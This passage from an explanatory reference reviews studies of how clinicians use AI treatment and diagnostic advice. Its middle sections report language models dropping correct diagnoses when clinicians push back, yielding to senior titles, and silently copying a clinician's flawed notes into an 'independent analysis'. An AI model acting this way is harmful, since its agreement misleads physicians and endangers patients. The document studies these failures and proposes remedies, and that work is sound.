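Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Two accepted some part of it every time, and three either followed it completely or overruled it. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating: they took the advice about fluid but not about vasopressors, changed the dose, or put off one part. One physician didn't object to the recommended vasopressor but wanted to start with fluid and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours.

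This sounds sensible, and it may often be. But the model scores each combination of doses as a package, so its estimate does not apply to half of one. Agreement with the senior physicians' majority choice was 63% without AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions with AI that departed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's advice. In the other 30, clinicians did something that neither the majority nor the model had recommended. (The drop was not statistically significant, and the case without AI always came first.)

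The system suggested 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The usual guideline is about 30 millilitres per kilogram, or more than two litres for most adults. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, and it gave no reason for departing from them. Eleven wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising her legs, which sends blood towards the heart and shows whether more fluid would help. The feature chart addressed none of these concerns and showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular group. One clinician rejected the advice because they couldn't see why a low blood urea level should favour fluid over vasopressors.

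### When advice changes the decision

Physicians may be more willing to change their minds when a question has a textbook answer. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a heart tracing and a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and breathless after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could revise. The advice came as prepared text for the first two questions and in a live chat for the other two. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

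Many of the gains came on the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the guideline answer, which was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and the rest would have seen the patient again in a week.

The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may come from the reconsidering itself. GPT-4 also received a written summary that named the abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category is the same without that abnormality.

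A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so they could not test whether physicians would resist it. When they repeated the prompts on the versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes advised arranging the stress test. This would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had already made.

Advice also has to arrive before the clinician decides. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* includes an experiment in which 35 clinicians listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated patients modelled on injured children. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and clinicians had until 30 seconds after each one ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For three patients, they had no support. For another three, a display collected the findings and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, once the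 report had ended, the same display added recommendations, 75% of which were right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

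An odds ratio above 1 favours the first option in each row. Only the middle result is statistically significant, so the experiment supports giving both information and recommendations rather than nothing, but it does not show that recommendations add anything to the information.

The timing of the answers raises further doubt about what the recommendations contributed. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet the final answers that clinicians chose during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was going to follow and 55% of the time when none was. Some of that gap arises because clinicians who chose a wrong answer during the report and later corrected it are not counted in these figures. The rest must have another cause, such as easier cases or chance.

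In a third of the decisions, clinicians had moved on before the recommendation appeared. When they did see it, they usually kept their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after right advice and abandoned 2 of 31 right answers after wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, that is a relative AI reliance of 0.23 and a relative self-reliance of 0.94.

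### Critiquing the physician's own plan

If clinicians already have a plan when the advice arrives, the system can start from that plan. Perry Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, describes a program called ATTENDING that did this for anaesthesia. (He is not the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, explains how it worked:

1. The physician described the patient's medical problems and proposed a plan, such as which drug to start the anaesthetic with and how to insert the breathing tube.
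2. The program traced the plan through a network of choices, in which each large decision led to smaller ones. The network linked these choices to what particular medical problems mean for anaesthesia.
3. It compared the risks of the proposed choices with those of the alternatives.
4. It wrote a commentary in ordinary prose that approved the acceptable choices and discussed the risks of the various techniques.

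Perry Miller chose this design because anaesthetists often have several good ways to proceed. A program that presents one as right may lead a doctor to take it too literally, or to stop using the program after disagreeing with it too often. In *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, Rennels and Miller (1988) present critiquing as a different form of explanation, built around the physician's thinking, whereas MYCIN's explanations followed the program's own rules.

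Another program, ONCOCIN, originally recommended cancer treatments. Its users resented having to justify themselves whenever they overruled it, so the developers changed it to wait for the doctor's plan, compare it step by step with its own, list the important differences and offer to explain each one.

The main benefit of critiquing is that a physician can keep an acceptable plan even if the program would have chosen a different one. She also has to think before she reads any advice, and she may have less to read. Physicians also make mistakes that a critiquing program could catch. In a study Gertner describes, expert judges compared the care of 97 injured patients with plans from a program called TraumAID. They found the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plans unacceptable in four. Common faults in the actual care were risky tests without good reason, missing treatments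 and delays in urgent treatment.

One drawback is that somebody has to enter the plan. Gertner's own system, TraumaTIQ, was designed to infer it from the doctor's orders. She imagines a trainee who orders a CT scan for a man bleeding from a gunshot wound to the abdomen. A senior surgeon points out that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the trainee should also X-ray the chest in case the bullet travelled upwards. A program could make the second comment only by working out its own plan, because the comment concerns something the trainee has forgotten.

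Doctors can also rely too much on a program by taking a lack of comments as approval. A program called HyperCritic read the records of patients with high blood pressure and commented on their treatment. Its comments agreed well with those of eight physicians who read the same records, but it made fewer comments and missed several kinds of problem.

Critiquing may also suit experienced doctors better than junior ones, who may not yet have a plan for the system to critique. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinicians using a system that predicts risk and recommends next steps. The senior clinicians challenged the system's logic, while the junior ones used it to organise their analysis.

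Better evidence on patients is hard to find. Rennels and Miller say the systems they describe are research prototypes and not in clinical use. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes a later critiquing system that gives a written explanation of why a prescription goes against a guideline. Its developers were still planning a randomised trial.

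### Mentioning an option can be enough

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested a modern approach related to the critique. They split AI displays into "reasoning cues", single pieces of information such as a risk score, an unusual finding or a possible plan. After observing six intensive-care teams, they asked 25 doctors in specialist training to treat four complicated sepsis patients, three with AI displays and one without.

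In one display, the doctor selected a plan and saw how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients and how those patients had fared. One doctor was inclined to stop giving fluid and start diuretics, which make the body lose fluid. After learning that "pretty much nobody did that", the doctor looked for another way to treat the excess fluid. The researchers saw four clear cases of doctors turning against a plan because it was rare. Such a change is an improvement only if the earlier clinicians' choices were better.

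The outcome figures can mislead in the same way as the vasopressor table. Another doctor chose diuretics for a man in his seventies because similar patients who received them had done better. But doctors often remove fluid late in sepsis, when a patient is already recovering, so the better survival may reflect the recovery rather than the diuretics.

For that same man, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered them, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The comparison group is so small that this could be chance, but it suggests that listing an option can itself persuade doctors. A designer who adds alternatives for balance should leave out those that no reasonable doctor would choose.

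A warning can also make doctors less cautious. One display flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag checked further and concluded that the valve problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

### Advice with conditions attached

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that states in advance what would change its advice. One patient was a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needed continuous oxygen and whose cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. The system put cautious local radiotherapy first, made more intensive treatment conditional on further tests, and named palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback.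 If a biopsy confirmed the cancer and the lungs could tolerate treatment, the doctors would go ahead. If not, they would switch to the fallback. If the tests were inconclusive, they would keep to the cautious option and reassess.

The researchers had 250 physicians write plans for nine cases each, three alone, three with retrieved reference material and three with the system. A panel of senior doctors had listed what a good plan for each case should cover, and the score, from 0 to 100, measures how fully a plan covered that list. The average score was 53.4 alone, 61.1 with the references and 66.3 with the system. The references and the system drew on the same knowledge base, so the 5.2-point difference between them (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.9) is the best estimate of what organising the material into conditional advice adds. The physicians improved most on alternative treatments and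 the conditions for choosing them.

It is less clear whether these plans were better. AI judges did the scoring, and when the researchers deleted relevant content from some texts to test the judges, the score fell by only 0.7 points on average and rose in 15 of 36 tests. Conditional advice also contains more links that can be wrong. At least one AI judge flagged a conflict, a faulty link or an omission in 12 of 40 complete outputs. No patient received treatment based on these plans. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company.

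### One piece of advice in three forms

To illustrate these differences with invented details, suppose the man with sepsis weighs 80 kilograms. The guideline amount of fluid is therefore 2.4 litres, and he has had 1.5. His mean blood pressure is 58, against a target of 65. His need for oxygen has risen from two to five litres a minute since he received the fluid. The physician plans to give another litre, while the system favours norepinephrine, a vasopressor.

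- **As a bare dose:** "Start norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Give no more fluid."
- **As a one-sided argument:** "Start norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute and give no more fluid. His mean blood pressure is 58, below the target of 65. He has heart failure, and his oxygen needs have more than doubled since he received 1.5 litres. Norepinephrine can raise his pressure without adding to the fluid in his lungs."
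- **As a critique of her plan:** "Another litre may bring his pressure up to 65, and he has had less than the 2.4 litres in the guideline. But he has heart failure, and his oxygen needs have more than doubled since the first 1.5 litres, so it may also make his breathing worse. The main alternative is norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Raising his legs would help to decide. If his circulation improves, give 250 millilitres and check again. If it does not, start norepinephrine. The preference for norepinephrine comes from past patients' records, and research has not settled which is better at this stage."

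If the system gives a dose without its reasons, the physician can't tell whether it has accounted for the patient's heart failure or the fluid he has already had. She might well start the drug but give some fluid anyway, as the negotiating clinicians did.

Every statement in the one-sided argument could be accurate. But the argument leaves out that the patient has had less fluid than the guideline suggests, that norepinephrine has its own risks, and that a test lasting a few minutes could help the clinician choose. If she follows the argument and he would have responded to fluid, she won't find out.

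The critique includes those points, but it takes longer to read and she has to enter her plan first. On a busy shift, the screen could show only the risk to his breathing and the leg test, then the rest when she asks. It still gives no estimate of how much either option would help, because nobody has a trustworthy figure for a man like him.

The system could also give a good critique of the clinician's plan when the plan itself is wrong. Infected fluid around the patient's lung may be keeping his blood pressure low, in which case he needs a drain as well as whatever she gives him to raise it. The system would mention the drain only if it had worked out its own plan for him instead of just checking hers.

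## Responding when the clinician disagrees

The physician may read the critique of her plan and still want to give the litre of fluid. If the system drops its objection as soon as she repeats herself, she may mistake its agreement for a second opinion when it has only repeated hers. But she also needs to be able to change its output when it has misread the film or lacks her latest bedside findings, which she can't do if it never drops an objection.

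In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany typically formed their own view first and then asked a language model to verify or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This check is of little use if the trainee can easily persuade the model. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right.

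Two ratios measure how a model handles disagreement. Corrigibility is the share of its initially wrong diagnoses that become right after a clinician argues for the right one. Resilience is the share of its initially right diagnoses that it keeps after a clinician argues for a wrong one. Both resemble ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised to measure how people respond to AI advice.

### Arguing with the models

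Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured both ratios on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning a model did before answering. They ran each case 20 times:

1. The model read the case and an expert's list of possible diagnoses, then wrote its own ranked list.
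2. If the right diagnosis was on the model's list, the researchers asked it to choose the likeliest one.
3. If it chose wrongly, a scripted clinician argued for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, the script argued for a wrong diagnosis that the published discussion had found hard to dismiss. Each argument gave five reasons drawn from the case.
4. The model reviewed the argument and gave its final diagnosis.

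One patient had pernicious anaemia, which results from poor absorption of vitamin B12. The script contained an argument for the wrong diagnosis, a disease in which antibodies destroy red blood cells. The argument was based on findings in the patient's record, which were an antibody test, a very high level of a marker of cell damage and an enlarged spleen.

In this table, the gap is the difference between the two switching rates.

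| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 20 |

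GPT-4o agreed with almost everything, so its agreement was useless as evidence. Qwen3 with reasoning rarely changed its diagnosis when the clinician disagreed. It kept 93% of its right diagnoses but also 88% of its wrong ones, so the first figure doesn't show better judgement.

The gap measures how well a model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. If a physician is right in half of her disagreements with a model, the model's final accuracy in those cases will be 50% plus half the gap. That gives about 52% for GPT-4o, 53% for Qwen3 with reasoning, 60% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 70% for GPT-5 without it. A model that never changed its answer, or always gave in, would score 50%.

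More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer when challenged, but no better at judging arguments. Based on these figures, using the most reasoning makes its final answer right more often only if the physician is right in fewer than about 40% of disagreements.

A concession from GPT-5 with reasoning is good evidence for the clinician's diagnosis, because the model is about four times as likely to accept a right argument as a wrong one. A refusal is only weak evidence against her diagnosis, because the model also refuses about three-quarters of right arguments. Without reasoning, GPT-5 refuses 14% of right arguments and 54% of wrong ones, so a refusal is stronger evidence against her diagnosis than a concession is for it.

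These comparisons are weakened by the fact that each model had its own set of wrong answers to correct. A better model gets only the harder cases wrong, which may partly explain its low corrigibility. The right diagnosis was also already on the model's list, so the experiment didn't test how a model would respond to a diagnosis it had not considered.

### Reasons, titles and numbers

Most models were more easily persuaded by a wrong diagnosis when it came with reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a right diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the script only named another one, and 45.7% of the time when it added five reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often after an argument (42.9%) than after a bare claim (73.9%). Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which disappeared when it reasoned at length. Lopez and colleagues suggest that these two models may examine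 reasons critically but treat a bare claim as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they did not test this explanation.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found a related pattern in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. When a user contradicted a model's correct answer to a health question, the model gave in 8.7% of the time if the user cited nothing, 6.6% if they cited an invented article and 5.7% if they cited invented guidelines. If the false claim came in the opening question instead, invented sources made it more persuasive. Models may examine a suspicious source more closely after they have already answered, and two of the five did devote more of their written reasoning to the user's evidence when it came after their answer.

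An invented clinical argument seems to be harder to resist than an invented citation. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested GPT-4o and two newer models on 308 exam-style questions. In one experiment, GPT-4o answered, and a physician then told it that it was wrong:

| Physician's message to GPT-4o | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
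|---|---|---|
| Another answer, no reasons | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Another answer, with reasons | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Another answer, with reasons and a senior title | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The 31.2% is alarming, but reasons also widened the gap between good and bad corrections from 18 points to 62. On this evidence, a system that ignored arguments would lose more than it gained, at least when the physician is right about as often as the system. The gap may overstate GPT-4o's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, though. The sound reasons came from the question bank's explanations, while GPT-4o wrote the false ones, which may have been less convincing. The wrong answers also included every incorrect option for each question, whereas Lopez and colleagues chose the wrong diagnosis that was hardest to dismiss.

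The speaker's stated expertise also affects whether a model changes its answer. When Zhu and colleagues attributed the same answers to a medical student or a specialist, GPT-4o switched to the student's answer 2.0% of the time and the specialist's 12.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 3.5% and 14.4%. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.7-plus, at 3.1% and 5.8%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 were less accurate when given correct answers attributed to a student than when given no advice.

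Models are also misled more by clinicians than by people with no medical training. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a wrong diagnosis that came either from experienced clinicians or from untrained neighbours. All seven were less accurate when it came from clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from other changes in wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini was 6.9 points less accurate when the diagnosis came from clinicians.

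Claude Sonnet 5 also gave way more often when more physicians disagreed, abandoning 2.8% of its right answers when one physician disagreed without proposing an alternative and 39.8% when three did. Both figures fell to zero when Zhu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the current guideline supported the model's answer. They did not show the model a guideline, and they added the sentence only when the model was right. The same sentence might protect a wrong answer equally well.

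### Copying the clinician's mistakes

A model can also adopt a clinician's mistakes when the clinician doesn't argue for them. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave each model a case and a clinician's notes, and told it to analyse the case independently and not to copy the notes. The flawed notes left out the right diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose. For the patient with pernicious anaemia, these included high-dose steroids and discharge with iron tablets. Physicians rated how much harm each step could do.

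With the flawed notes, the right diagnosis appeared on the models' lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and 29.8 points less often for GPT-4o. Over the 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Counting a step that appears even once in 20 runs is a strict test, but GPT-4o's average response also contained 34 percentage points more of the harmful steps than it did without the notes. GPT-4o also copied heavily from notes that real clinicians had written in a trial, which the section on daily use describes.

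When a system defers to the clinician without saying so, the deference is harder to notice than open agreement. A physician who reads "you are right, it is heart failure" knows that the system had her opinion when it answered. But if the system returns her own mistaken plan under the heading "independent analysis", it looks like confirmation.

Some models may have looked more resistant than they are because they remembered published answers. Lopez and colleagues report that models did no better on cases published before their training data ended, but their table shows a significant difference for all four configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With flawed notes, the basic version listed the right diagnosis in 76% of runs on older cases and 59% on newer ones.

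### Remedies and their costs

**Stating the clinician's uncertainty.** Lopez and colleagues prefaced the notes with a sentence in which the clinician admitted to low confidence and possible errors. Flawed notes had lowered GPT-5's rate of listing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the added sentence eliminated that drop without reducing the benefit of good notes. GPT-5 also copied far fewer mildly and moderately harmful steps. The sentence was less reliable at preventing it from copying the most dangerous steps, and under one version of the instructions GPT-5 repeated more potentially fatal steps than it had without the sentence. (The sample prompt published for this test contains the right diagnosis and tests. This looks like a copying error, because a separate instruction that described the clinician as inexperienced worked about as well with the notes unchanged.) The researchers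 report results only for shared notes, so the effect on arguments is unknown.

A hospital can run the model many times on the same input and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of severely harmful ones from 41.0% to 9.7%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps. The filter removes occasional errors but not errors the model repeats in most runs, so with GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still got through.

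For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's view before telling it the physician's, although they did not test this as a remedy. This should prevent the model from copying her diagnosis, since it hasn't seen it, but it won't necessarily make the model firmer when she objects. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in 2.8 times as often when users challenged an answer as when the false claim was in the first question. The main benefit is that the physician can compare the model's original answer with what it says after she objects. She can still record her own diagnosis first, as long as the model can't read it.

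In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of keeping a correct diagnosis under pressure. Training raised the share of correct answers it kept through three rounds of pressure from 1.6% to 99.8%, but a model trained this way accepted only 60% of valid corrections. A model trained with another method accepted 98% of valid corrections but kept only about 11% of its correct answers. The first method scores much higher on the paper's combined measure, 90% to 36%, largely because most of the initial answers were correct. The ranking could reverse on cases where the model's first answer is usually wrong.

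### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the switching rates don't describe what a hospital would buy today. Zhu and colleagues found that titles and numbers still influence Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and seven open-weight models. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without offering new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that does not exist, the figures were 0% and 2.8%, respectively. Both did much better than older models such as Gemma-3-27B, which adopted the invented disease half the time.

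The problem extends beyond adopting the patient's diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was not always right, but the patient had supplied no new evidence for any of them. Manoranjan and colleagues did not test clinicians, so a physician might do better or worse against these models.

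### A procedure for disagreements

These results suggest a way to respond, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The examples below use the man with the cough, before he developed sepsis. Under the invented weights given earlier, the probability of pneumonia is 80%, four times that of heart failure.

The physician's message may contain a new finding, a reason to interpret a known finding differently, or only her conclusion. The system should add any new findings to the record and classify the case again, leaving out her diagnosis, her job title, how often she has repeated herself, and the system's own previous answer. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes experiments on intensive-care records and warns that a model's earlier beliefs and new patient evidence are not interchangeable.

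The clinician's experience is evidence too, and a specialist deserves more deference than a student. But if the system adds her opinion to its estimate, she will count it twice, because she already holds that opinion. The system can use her experience better by asking what she has noticed.

Suppose the clinician writes, "I've seen hundreds of these. It's heart failure." The system replies, "Pneumonia is still more likely, at about 80%. That figure already accounts for his heart failure and the missed tablets. Did you find anything on examination that isn't in the record, such as swollen legs?"

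If the clinician answers that fluid sometimes collects on one side only, she has given a reason. The system should check it against a source and, if the source supports it, give the one-sided patch less weight. Halving the patch's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 would lower the probability of pneumonia to 67%. The system would then reply, "That makes the patch weaker evidence. Pneumonia is still the most likely diagnosis, at 67%."

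**The system should say what would change its conclusion.** If the odds favor pneumonia over heart failure by 4 to 1, a finding has to be more than four times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia to put heart failure first. When the clinician asks, "What would change your answer?", the system can reply, "A BNP far above the patient's usual level would put heart failure first, and one at his usual level would make pneumonia more likely." Because the system answers before the result arrives, the clinician can see if it later explains the result away.

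When new evidence changes the system's answer, the system should say so and name the evidence. Suppose it has put pneumonia at 80% and heart failure at 20%, and the patient's BNP then comes back at three times his usual level. If such a result is eight times as common in heart failure as in pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia fall from 4 to 0.5, and its probability from 80% to 33%. The clinician writes, "The BNP is three times his baseline." The system replies, "Heart failure is now more likely, at about 67%. The BNP result reversed my earlier answer, which was pneumonia at 80%. The fever is still unexplained, so he may have both." If the system simply agreed, she could not tell whether the BNP result or her persistence had changed its answer.

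**The system should record an unresolved disagreement.** Suppose the laboratory is slow and the clinician has to act before the BNP result arrives. She writes, "I'm starting diuretics and holding the antibiotics until the BNP is back." The system replies, "Recorded. You favour heart failure because the patient missed his tablets. The system's classification is still pneumonia, based on the fever and the one-sided patch. The BNP is due at 18:00, and this case will reappear on your list then." The note should include her reason so that later readers can see why she overruled the system. The system should then stop arguing until there is a new finding, because repeating an argument adds no evidence.

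The system should ask the clinician to bring in a third person when the wrong choice could do serious harm before the next result arrives. For example, a patient's blood pressure drops at 17:00, and the physician writes, "That's his heart. Still no antibiotics." The system replies, "It could be his heart, but it could also be sepsis, in which case waiting for the BNP could be dangerous. Please ask the senior doctor on call to see him now, before you decide against antibiotics."

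The senior doctor should examine the man and his film before hearing either opinion, so that neither influences hers. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute, since it would probably make the same mistakes. The system also shouldn't treat the senior doctor's opinion as a deciding vote on its estimate. If she agrees with the physician but reports no new finding, the two doctors decide on the treatment and the system's estimate stays in the record unchanged.

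## Preventing over-reliance in daily use

A physician who argued hard with the system about one patient may accept its next twenty labels without checking them. Suppose that later that evening she reads "pneumonia, lower right lung" in another record before she has seen the X-ray. She looks there, finds a greyish area and agrees. She doesn't look closely at the top of the left lung, where leaked air has made part of the lung collapse.

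### How over-reliance arises

She started from the label and her judgement stayed close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The label also led her to look for findings that fit it, which is confirmation bias. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) note in *Do as AI say* that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer first.

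Fluent text can strengthen both effects. Xu and colleagues think written explanations mislead lay readers partly because they connect visible features to a conclusion in a complete story, which makes readers feel they understand. The text can also change what people see. Someone who has just read "irregular border" may see a blurred edge as irregular.

Time pressure could either increase or reduce a doctor's reliance on the AI. A tired doctor with a full waiting room has less energy to check the AI's classifications, so she may simply accept them. But *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites research in which physicians under heavy mental load rejected algorithmic advice more often, to keep control of the decision.

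Skill matters too, because a clinician who reads X-rays poorly has little to check the advice against.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

Gaube and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to each of 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each X-ray came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

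Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. A hospital that asked its radiologists what they thought of such a system would therefore learn little about whether they followed its advice.

Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both films that came with wrong advice, and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues call the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical", but two films are too few to show whether these are real types of doctor or the result of luck. If every radiologist had an even chance on each film, 25% would miss both and 25% would get both right, close to the observed 28%. The difference between radiologists and other physicians is more convincing, and it fits the idea that skill helps protect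 doctors against wrong advice.

Wrong advice was especially damaging when the abnormality was somewhere readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Some readers would have missed those abnormalities unaided, and since everyone received advice on every film, the experiment can't show how many errors the advice caused.

### Two trials with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from over-relying on AI advice they are free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's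 recommendations alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
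| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows measure much the same thing. Syfrah (2025), a website that reprints trial registrations, lists 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and one point for each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding.

If these averages cover all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those three. The effect on participants who read the bad advice may be larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

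The course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but everyone had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. In a companion trial that included such a group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, physicians did better with advice that contained errors in half the cases than with no advice. That is a big assumption, because neither trial was designed for this comparison.

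Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge is a change in presentation that steers people without taking away any option. The researchers randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues, which the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes:

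- **An accuracy figure.** The top of the panel showed how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- **A traffic light.** Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

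Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that a change to the screen can help, though the true benefit could be small. The score combines results for sound and flawed recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors.

Besides reminding the physician to be careful, the traffic light gives her three models' ratings of the advice, which may simply have shown her which recommendations to distrust. That would be useful in a hospital too, but only if the light turns red for errors the system makes by itself. A person planted the errors in this trial, and models may spot those more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice. Before relying on such a light, a developer should count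 how often it stays orange or green when the system's own diagnosis is wrong.

### Signs of over-reliance in the logs

A hospital has to look for over-reliance in its records of use, because it has no planted errors to count. Cenacchi and colleagues' software logs the system's output, the clinician's action (accept, raise the severity, lower it or defer), the final decision and the time. To measure reliance, the hospital must also record the clinician's first judgement and, once it is known, the true diagnosis.

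The acceptance rate alone means little. If a system is right 95% of the time and a physician accepts 95% of its labels, she may have caught every error or none. The clearest sign of over-reliance is that she abandons her own diagnosis about as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right. Weaker signs are that she accepts a label before opening the film, or decides within seconds on films that take her colleagues a minute.

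Clinicians can change their answers after reading an AI's opinion without simply deferring to it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) kept transcripts of clinicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 43 clinicians answered first and then read the AI's opinion. The 14 who never asked it anything all changed their answers. But across the whole group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

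Problems also show up in a department's logs long before they show up in one doctor's. In the invented example near the start of this reference, a physician read 100 films, but she was right and the system wrong on only five. Estimating how often she defers to the system on such films, to within about 10 percentage points, takes roughly 100 of them, so she would have to read nearly 2,000 films in all.

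### Who answers first

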